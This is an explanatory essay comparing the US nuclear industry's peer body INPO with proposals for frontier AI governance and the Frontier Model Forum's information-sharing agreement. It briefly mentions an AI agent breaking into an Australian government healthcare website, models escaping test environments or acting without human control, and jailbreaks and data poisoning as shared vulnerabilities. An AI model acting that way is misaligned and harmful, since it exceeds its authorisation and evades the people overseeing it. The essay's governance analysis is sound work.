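# Whether Frontier AI Developers Can Share Safety Information as Nuclear Operators Do

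## How the US nuclear industry's peer body works

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit company in Atlanta through which the operators of US nuclear power plants inspect one another and exchange reports of what goes wrong. The operators pay for it, lend it staff and supply its board. It has no legal authority over them, and the public sees very little of what it finds. People have considered copying it in other industries that can do great damage, such as offshore oil and banking.

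A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. As of December 2026 the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which offer the strongest models available to the public; the best Chinese developers are some months behind. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that four AI companies founded in 2023. How far the nuclear lessons apply to AI depends on how INPO works and on the kind of industry it works in.

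### Why the utilities founded it

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate, and it concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough. The industry, it said, should also "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. An industry committee also recommended an institute to deal with the problems of running plants, according to an account published by the National Academies. The utilities had a selfish reason to agree. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", meaning that one more accident anywhere could finish them all. *Our history*, a page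 by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, dates its formal founding to December 1979.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and in a January 2025 text included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO is an interested party, so its claims about results call for more caution than its descriptions of procedure. According to the 2025 text, every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. INPO has 22 members. They run 94 reactors at 54 sites, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from dues, and its staff of about 375 includes employees on loan from the operators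 for 18 to 24 months. For 2025 it also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments, many of them on inspection teams.

### From a plant's report to a recommendation for all

In an industry like nuclear power, an event is an occurrence that meets an agreed definition and must therefore be reported. INPO's 2007 report describes one that began when a station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which powers safety equipment when the grid fails. The damage could have disabled the generator. Other stations read the event report and could inspect their own engines before any of them broke down.

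The filing deadline depends on the event's priority. Plants must file a preliminary record of the most urgent events within six business days of discovery. They have about a month for a middle group, and 90 days to file a complete, final record for the rest. Other members can read these records in a database. In the mid-2000s, US stations filed more than 2,000 records a year, or 30 to 40 per station.

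INPO's staff then screen the reports, tag them and judge their significance, so that plant managers can use them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, endorsed this arrangement in the early 1980s because it spared each plant from having to pay a large staff to sift raw data from the whole industry.

When a lesson applies widely, INPO sends out its own document, called an INPO Event Report, at one of four levels. Level 1 and Level 2 reports contain recommendations that members must follow. Level 3 and Level 4 reports describe important events or trends without making recommendations. INPO can issue mandatory recommendations after a single serious event or a series of smaller ones. In 2014, for example, it issued a Level 1 report after a bad trend in engineering events across the industry.

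The recommendations often concern people more than hardware. In 2002, after workers found serious damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, INPO issued a report of the same kind, under an older name. INPO asked managers and supervisors at every station to work through a case study of the event. Stations also had to assess periodically how much their own organisation respected nuclear safety, and to identify abnormal readings that nobody could readily explain. INPO's inspectors later reviewed what each station had done.

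### The inspection, the rating and the insurer

Inspection distinguishes INPO from a body that only circulates information. A team visits each plant about every two years. The visits alternate between reviews under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, which have historically brought 18 to 25 people, and visits by a smaller team, whose size depends on how well the plant has been doing. The evaluation is done partly by peers, since the teams include staff of other operators who do the same jobs at their own plants. The teams watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and review areas such as maintenance, training and the quality of leadership. They also check whether the plant's response to the Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations has worked.

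Checking how a station has responded to earlier recommendations can itself uncover problems. INPO's 2007 report describes a visit during which a team doing this check found a transformer fault that would probably have led to catastrophic failure.

At the end of the evaluation, the team rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin to nuclear safety). By 2007, no plant had received a 5 for over a decade. Plants rated 3 or 4 tended to have widespread equipment problems, weak habits of self-criticism and leaders who set low standards. The operator's chief executive hears the result at a closing meeting, where the team often shares impressions that it would not put in writing.

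The role of fellow chief executives is less clear. The rating grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives. INPO prepared indicators on every station for the workshop, including a judgement of its overall performance, and gave them to each chief executive. The board then decided that INPO should make such an assessment after every evaluation and share it privately with the chief executive concerned. According to the 2025 text, members do not share plant-specific details of evaluations. By INPO's account, then, a good or middling score stays largely between INPO and the company, and peers become involved when a plant does badly or refuses to act. INPO's head speaks to the operator's head and, if that fails, to the operator's board of directors. The company may have to appear before INPO's board, made up largely of chief executives of other operators. Chief executives also meet at a yearly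 conference, where the NRC's then chair, David Wright, appeared in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

A poor evaluation can have financial consequences as well as cause embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities, that covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement power. Its members have instructed INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports, which NEIL reads for anything that affects whether it can insure them. The results affect what members pay, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report. However, GAO found in 1991 that the companies insuring plants against liability to the public did not receive the reports. INPO's last resort is to suspend a member, and it warned that a suspended operator would find it harder to get insurance at all. As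 of 2007, it had never needed to suspend one.

### What INPO keeps secret and what the regulator can do

Members may not pass INPO's reports outside their own organisations. They agree to use what they learn to run their plants better and never for commercial advantage, and they try to keep INPO and its documents out of lawsuits. INPO officials told GAO that confidentiality is needed because people talk frankly to inspectors only if their words will not be made public. They also argued that a company under public criticism would become defensive and have no energy to do more than the rules required. A federal district court gave the argument for confidentiality some support in 1990, when it held that the NRC could withhold INPO's event reports from people who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

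INPO's secrecy kept some safety information from the public. GAO counted about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the plants privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless. Plants must also report events directly to the NRC, and those reports are public, so people could still learn about the events themselves. They missed INPO's analysis and the knowledge that a fault at one plant might be present at others. INPO's confidential exchange therefore supplements a public record that the law requires, and has never had to replace it.

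The NRC cannot punish a plant merely for ignoring an INPO recommendation, because INPO's standards deliberately exceed federal requirements. In August 1990, the NRC instructed its resident inspectors, who work at the plants, to read INPO's evaluation reports but not to keep copies or base regulatory action on them. If a report raised an urgent safety question, the inspectors were to ask the operator what it had done about it. If ignoring a recommendation also breaks a federal rule, the NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine or, in the extreme case, suspend or revoke the plant's licence. INPO has accepted an obligation to ensure that the NRC learns of any such breach if the operator fails to report it.

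The two bodies rely on each other more than this division of labour suggests. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of inspection because INPO was carrying out similar and more comprehensive ones. The NRC also accepts training programmes accredited through INPO as meeting a federal requirement. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, now the NRC's chair, has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Nieh also called INPO's process far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

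US plants run better than they did in the early 1980s, when a typical plant had a capacity factor (its output as a share of the possible maximum) of 63 percent and six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Observers disagree on how much of this improvement is due to INPO. A 1998 modelling study at MIT credited INPO with reducing unexpected shutdowns. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) divides the credit among the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a new approach to regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture exists to the protest movements against nuclear plants.

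### Five conditions behind the model

The standard history of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which takes its title from McCarthy's remark. Rees argues that self-regulation by an industry can be remarkably effective, although people usually expect companies to go easy on themselves. Under what he calls "communitarian regulation", the operators came to behave as a community with common standards and put pressure on those who fell short. Rees also grouped the lessons of the Kemeny Commission under four themes, all of which INPO's inspections cover. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists them as management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism.

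People from INPO tend to credit its success to its design. James Ellis, a former INPO chief executive, named five factors at a Hoover Institution seminar on whether finance could use the model: direct dealings with company heads, a single mandate, a system of evaluations and advisory groups, frequent accountability, and independence from any one company. Another industry could write all five into the charter of a new body, but it would have much more trouble reproducing the circumstances in which INPO grew up.

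Rees, later comparisons with finance and oil, and INPO's own procedures suggest five such circumstances: few members running similar plants, a shared fate in which one operator's accident hurts them all, little competition for customers, a licensing regulator that backs the peer body, and stable technology with agreed definitions of events. No single study lists them in this form. The evidence comes largely from one success, so these circumstances give reasons to expect a peer body to work or struggle, but don't prove that any of them is indispensable.

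A report from one plant is useful at another because the members run similar plants. The warning about the diesel generator was worth reading because safety systems at many stations contain similar components. The similarity also qualifies outsiders to inspect a plant, because a maintenance supervisor from one utility can recognise bad practice at another. The small membership helps too, since the heads of 22 companies can know one another and a laggard cannot easily hide. Reactors of new design could make the members less alike, and several of the start-ups developing them have been slow to join.

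Shared fate means that an accident at one company seriously harms all the others. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) gives the economic reason for it in nuclear power. Electricity can come from other sources, so a frightened public can give up reactors altogether, as Germany decided to do after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Banks have less reason to police one another, because governments regard finance as essential and the survivors of a crash can expect to stay in business. A 1997 article by Rees and Neil Gunningham, quoted at the start of *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, had already made the general point. Nuclear power and chemicals were its best examples of industries that saw self-control as perhaps a matter of survival. Nuclear operators also share part of their fate by contract. According to Captive International, their mutual insurer, NEIL,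 may demand up to ten times the annual premium from each member, though it has never done so.

Competition for customers discourages sharing because it rewards companies that take risks to get ahead and gives every company a reason to withhold information. For most of INPO's history, operators felt little of either pressure. Public agencies regulated what plant owners earned, so, as Taylor and Wolak point out, an operator had little to gain from cutting corners. They added that changes in the electricity business over the previous 20 years had made the problem of nuclear safety more like the one in finance. Some US operators now compete, and according to INPO's 2025 text, they still share safety lessons but keep power-market data to themselves. That suggests competition matters most where the safety lesson and the commercial secret are the same piece of information. They seldom are for a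 utility, since customers cannot tell whether their electricity came from a well-inspected plant. Participants in the Hoover Institution seminar named both competition and trade secrets as obstacles to an INPO for finance.

A licensing regulator is a public authority that can grant or withdraw the permission a company needs to operate. The clearest argument for backing a peer body with one comes from the oil industry. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the national commission on the disaster concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that offshore companies would not reduce risk enough without effective government oversight. The commission also concluded that oversight alone would not be enough, and it wanted chief executives to press one another to do better. According to *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for the British rail industry, the commission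 favoured a self-policing body like INPO as a supplement to regulation. In the US nuclear industry, this regulatory backing may be weakening. Bowen and Ponangi (2026) describe developments over the preceding year that together challenged the NRC's independence, and they suggest that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator.

The last condition is stable technology with agreed definitions, which nuclear operators have long had. Federal regulations spell out what a plant must report, including shutdowns and departures from its technical specifications. An automatic emergency shutdown means the same thing at every plant, so INPO can count such shutdowns, compare plants and notice when the number rises, as it did in late 2023 and early 2024. The industry agreed on a common set of performance indicators in the mid-1980s and has set long-term targets for them since 1990. The machines also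 changed slowly, so a lesson about a valve or a transformer could stay useful for decades. No new US plant was completed between 1996 and 2012, when Taylor and Wolak were writing. INPO still keeps its old event reports in a searchable archive, and crews read short digests of past mistakes before routine jobs.

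## Three views on copying the nuclear model

People who look to the nuclear industry for lessons about AI disagree over how much of INPO the developers could reproduce. Some think the companies can form a similar club now, without waiting for a law. Others think such a body will work only if every frontier developer must join and a government agency supervises it. A third group wants government to control the developers directly, because they think the two industries differ too much or do not trust the companies. The camps overlap, since advocates of a club may also want regulation, and the best-known advocate of direct regulation runs a company that makes voluntary commitments.

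### A club the companies could form now

In an October 2026 opinion piece for the science site Live Science, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj wrote that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. Walter McCarthy had used almost the same words about the utilities. Bhardwaj wrote that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may take that as permission to do the same.

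Bhardwaj thinks the danger is already real, because companies have lost control of their models. His example is an AI agent that broke into an Australian government healthcare website. He expects that, without more care, such an incident will eventually do large-scale harm, perhaps by shutting down an electricity grid or a city's water supply, or by causing wrong diagnoses across a health system. The companies would then lose credibility and face legal consequences, so they have a selfish reason to act before that happens. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential, but he asks what the companies can do in the meantime and offers the nuclear industry as proof that firms in this position can regulate themselves.

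His comparison combines two kinds of dependence. The utilities had reason to make one another more careful because an accident at one would hurt them all. An AI company that speeds up because a rival has done so might prefer that everyone slow down, but until the others do, it has an interest in keeping up. Inspections and shared lessons could reduce accidents, but to stop a race, the members of a club would have to agree on limits and keep to them even when they could gain by breaking them.

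Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. He treats this as a collective action problem, in which each company acts rationally but all end up worse off. Every developer benefits from the industry's good reputation, but one that cuts corners bears only part of the harm if that reputation is lost. Shared fate therefore gives companies a motive to police one another, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

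Simpson and colleagues make a more cautious case for voluntary action. They chose aviation and nuclear power because human safety is paramount in both and because industry bodies did much to improve it. They derived four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They concluded that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in AI, since the frontier companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. They also wanted to avoid overburdening the companies.

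Simpson and colleagues addressed five of their recommendations to industry bodies. They had in mind the Frontier Model Forum and the larger US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the government convened. Two more recommendations are for national regulators, so even this defence of voluntary work gives the state a role. Simpson and colleagues also thought that voluntary initiatives deserved more scrutiny because strategies for reducing AI risk had come to rely on them so heavily.

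Another advantage of a club is that it can be set up quickly. The utilities created INPO in about nine months without waiting for Congress to design it, though the NRC already regulated them. Membership can also save money, according to Jeff Place of INPO, who told Camacho that costs fall when operators help one another improve. If the same were true of AI, a developer would benefit from joining even in years without an accident.

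### A body that every developer must join

Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, doubts that voluntary commitments can survive competition. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published on the legal site Lawfare in April 2026, he notes that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee that had covered its new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, facing the same problem, cut the time it spent testing models before release. A company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and it may then lose the investors whose money it needs to train the next model. Thomas concludes that companies will keep giving up a little safety at a time until something binds all of them.

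An ordinary government agency could set binding rules for AI companies, but Thomas thinks it would struggle to write good ones. The companies keep secret much of what the agency would need to know, and some of the rest is know-how that only their staff have. Government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret the information. The technology also changes faster than the law. Rules written for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4.

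He also doesn't think lawsuits can fill the gap. The worst harms the companies warn of would be irreversible, and a company knows that a catastrophe would bankrupt it whatever the courts decided. Rules therefore have to take effect before a dangerous model reaches the public.

Thomas looks to finance for an answer. A self-regulatory organisation, in the American sense, is an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, has regulated through such bodies since 1934. One of them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), oversees stockbrokers. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's and about twelve times INPO's. FINRA and INPO are both industry bodies, but they have very different powers.

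| | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary in law, though every operator of a US commercial plant belongs. 22 members. | Compulsory for every firm that trades securities as a broker-dealer. More than 3,000 members. |
| Rule-making | INPO sets standards above the federal minimum and shares them in confidence. | FINRA writes the rules, subject to SEC approval and public comment. |
| Sanctions | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs and, as a last resort, suspension. | Fines, restitution, suspension and permanent bars. Members can appeal to FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court. |
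| Supervision | None. The NRC regulates the plants but not INPO. | The SEC sets requirements for the board, most of whose directors must be independent of the industry. |

FINRA can change its rules fairly quickly. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the public can comment on it and the SEC can reverse it for the next 60 days. A major revision needs public comment and approval first, which often takes a few months. Thomas thinks an AI body could use the faster procedure to update its tests as models improve, and the slower one to add new duties.

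In his plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds, which could be based on computing power, revenue and research spending, to join the industry body. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that body, giving it the legal authority it now lacks. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Developers would lend research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules, much as nuclear operators lend staff to INPO. Fees would fund the body, so it could pay market wages. The agency would make the final decisions on rules and punishments, partly because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give private organisations.

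The rules would cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous autonomous AI behaviour, but not lost jobs or copyright. Thomas imagines a developer whose new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to reduce the risk or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the industry body failed to act, the agency could go to court.

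Thomas thinks compulsory membership would end the race. No company would fall behind by investing in safety if all its rivals had to meet the same standard. A statute could also let competitors agree on standards without breaking antitrust law. He believes the idea could pass Congress because those who want one federal law to replace state AI laws need votes from the safety camp, which cannot get binding rules if the industry blocks all legislation.

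Thomas describes INPO as an unsupervised self-regulatory organisation, which the industry created after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island. Because the NRC regulates the plants too, INPO is a weak precedent for a club with no regulator behind it. FINRA is also a limited model, because Thomas's account of it mentions nothing like INPO's exchange of event reports. FINRA examines firms, investigates suspected violations and punishes violators. A developer that had to report a near miss to a body with those powers might disclose as little as the rules allowed. INPO's officials gave a similar reason for keeping their own inspections confidential. It might help to offer a safe harbour, which is a legal promise not to use a report made in good faith against the company that made it.

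Trout would also use compulsion, but to make developers carry insurance. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own, as the utilities own NEIL. It would cover a few major developers against the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout argues that this discipline could help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because market forces do little to prevent those. He does not expect the companies to set up such an insurer unprompted, so legislators would have to require the cover and stop each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but it did not fund the research.

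Thomas gives insurers a smaller role. He notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer because data about the risk was secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. They eventually succeeded by requiring familiar precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. Thomas thinks insurance can stop the worst practices in this way, but that frontier AI needs somebody to identify the best ones.

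On 14 July 2026, three months after Thomas's article, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took up the same model and called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body along the lines of FINRA. Developers would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Hassabis believes that human-level AI may be "a few short years away", as quoted in The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, and he wanted the body to be at work before the end of the year.

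Rivals welcomed the plan. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own standards body, under the working name SAFA.

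Hassabis's body would start out closer to INPO than to FINRA. Its few members would fund it and submit to it by choice, whereas a broker-dealer that stays out of FINRA cannot trade. During the voluntary phase, a developer in a hurry could decline to hand over its model, and the others would then face the competitive pressure that Thomas describes. The government's role in Hassabis's plan could make refusal awkward, but that would deter developers less than the threat of losing the right to operate.

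### Direct control by government

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the state to have more power than Hassabis does, and to have it sooner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans that they and Altman published that summer. All three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US civil aviation. The new agency would be able to block model releases from its first day. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Altman preferred an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and its leverage would be access to models and markets.

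In June 2026, Amodei argued in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that advances this fast. The paper's legislative framework would require developers to publish summaries of their test results, their methods for evaluating catastrophic risk, and regular reports on their overall level of risk, and to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. California and New York already require some of these publications. The framework relies on public disclosure, whereas INPO depends on keeping its findings private.

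Amodei accepts that companies can improve one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company publishes its safety methods, others adopt them, and responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to follow. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, almost without fail. This is voluntary influence among peers, but it works through publicity and recruitment and doesn't require a club. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, since it presents his own company's success as good for safety.

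Amodei still wants legislation, because he thinks AI has entered a period so dangerous that the industry has to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported his warning that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. His proposed law has five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block training that it judged too risky. A developer might also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a complete halt to development because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead and believes that companies can build AI safely.

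This plan departs sharply from INPO in its use of embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors more than INPO's visiting teams. An evaluator from outside the industry has no product to sell, so a developer could show them things it would hide from a competitor. But the developer would lose the advice of people who do the same job at other companies. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

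Amodei's critics say that such plans would give the largest companies too much influence over their own rules. Economists and lawyers call this danger regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The Next Web explained that this might happen even with sensible safety rules, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and Washington connections to get through a demanding certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

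Matt Stoller, a critic of corporate monopolies, goes further in a September 2026 essay for The Lever, excerpted in nuclear-news' *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). He grants that AI products are risky, perhaps even a threat to human existence, but sees a more immediate danger in letting the people who build these products decide how society governs them. He finds it suspicious that companies warned of the end of civilisation while preparing to sell shares at enormous valuations. He would apply ordinary law, such as the rules on negligence and criminal fraud, to the powerful people in charge. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

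David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, shares Stoller's suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. In September 2026 he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting as though the government had to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, according to nuclear-news' *Trump rejects AI giants' warnings of existential threat* (2026). If their unreleased models frightened them, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He told CBS News that safety was the developers' own responsibility (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" when it was published, Axios reported.

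The charge of capture therefore applies to every proposal, to varying degrees. It applies most to a private club, whose members set standards that outsiders cannot see. Thomas replies that every scheme carries the risk, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. The industry body he proposes would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence, so he wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He doubts that the cost of compliance would keep newcomers out of a business in which training a model already costs billions of dollars. He also points to reforms that followed scandals in finance. The SEC required more varied governing boards, with seats for the public, after a scandal in 1994, and FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after Bernie Madoff's fraud.

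Sacks's alternative avoids capture because it has no common body. It depends on a company being willing to slow down while its rivals carry on, and Thomas's examples of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this is hard.

Another argument for direct control is that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found the same differences noted repeatedly. AI consists of software, which is harder to monitor than uranium. It advances at unprecedented speed and has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments initially controlled nuclear technology. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the one about nuclear dangers that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Most writers who examined an IAEA for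 AI stressed the limits of that model.

These differences are weaker objections to the INPO model than they first appear. Much of the literature that Hatz reviewed concerns weapons, arms races and treaties. Civil nuclear operators, like AI developers, include private companies, and INPO's inspectors do not have to find hidden uranium. The speed of AI development remains a serious obstacle, since INPO developed its methods around machines that changed slowly.

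Hatz found the literature on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic. Researchers in this area think AI regulators can build on proven methods from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries if they adapt them. Some want developers to show in advance that their activities keep risks below a set threshold. Several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response, which favours supervision over a self-governing club. Hatz also cites Ortega's recommendation that developers decide beforehand which kinds of event they must report, which would be useful under any of the three arrangements.

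Hatz's main conclusion is that comparing two very different things can still be useful. A comparison can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people will consider and help them avoid methods that will not transfer. If INPO would fail in AI, knowing why would help people design something else. Some of the writers she reviewed caution against relying too heavily on history, which offers a single case and no way to see what would otherwise have happened.

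### The facts in dispute

The disagreements are partly about values, such as how far to trust companies or the state. Four of them turn on matters of fact:

- **Can developers agree on what counts as an event?** Without a common definition, the members of a club would not know what to report, and a regulator could not tell when a company had failed to report it.
- **Would an accident at one company seriously harm the others?** Bhardwaj's case depends on it. If customers simply moved to a rival, that rival would have less reason to prevent the accident.
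- **Does competition over products stop companies from sharing safety information?** Thomas thinks competition defeats voluntary commitments, while Amodei thinks it can also spread good practice.
- **Can peer sharing work without a licensing regulator, and with foreign rivals outside the group?** INPO has always had the NRC behind it, and its members do not lose customers to power plants in China.

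## What AI developers' forums do and what they lack

Frontier developers have already shared some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of announcements, and the six companies have had an agreement to exchange information since March 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan a second body, SAFA, to set standards. The Forum has far less money than INPO, and it does not inspect its members or require them to report anything.

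### A small body with a select membership

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify good practice and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society exchange information. The Forum concentrates on severe risks to the public, especially from advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not lobby and, like INPO, is a non-profit funded by its members' fees.

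Each member company of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the board members, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. Anthropic sends its head of global affairs, for example, and OpenAI its head of national security policy. The chief executives on INPO's board can order changes at their own plants and press other chief executives as equals, whereas most of the Forum's board members would first have to persuade their own superiors.

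The Forum had revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. In each year it spent more than half of its money on programmes and more than a third on administration. The annual report does not state how many staff it has. INPO's budget is about $110 million, or $5 million per member, compared with $500,000 per member for the Forum. Some of that gap reflects the cost of visiting 54 sites, but $3 million would not pay for inspections on anything like INPO's scale.

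The Forum also manages a separate research fund of about $12 million, with contributions from its founders and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Both developers and regulators can use it. This shared research is useful, but it differs from INPO's distinctive work of finding out what goes wrong at its own members.

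The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* rules require an applicant to provide evidence that it can build or deploy frontier models and that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. The applicant must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and promise to support the Forum financially for at least three years. INPO includes every operator, even the weakest, because an accident at the weakest would hurt the rest. The Forum's rules could exclude a developer with a poor safety record, even though the others have most reason to fear an accident there.

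All six of the Forum's members are American. Nvidia and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, are not members, although both signed a White House safety accord in 2026 alongside four companies that are. The leading Chinese developers are also absent, though the Forum's definition of a frontier model would not necessarily exclude them. It covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer a few months behind the leaders could qualify.

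### What the members share

The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to work out the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement. Sharing is voluntary and initially open only to members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement's full text is not public.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model, such as poisoned training data or a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. A member reporting a threat might describe the attacker or the method of attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon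 or acting without human control.

None of these categories plainly covers a developer's own mistakes. A member might report an AI agent's escape from a test environment under capabilities of concern, but it is less clear where it would report that a manager had cut short a safety test, or that nobody had read the alerts from a monitoring system. INPO's recommendations often concern failures of this kind, as they did after the damage at Davis-Besse.

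The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. For example, a member may use a rival's information to test its own models or to create artificial training data that corrects a known safety gap. INPO's members accept a similar limit.

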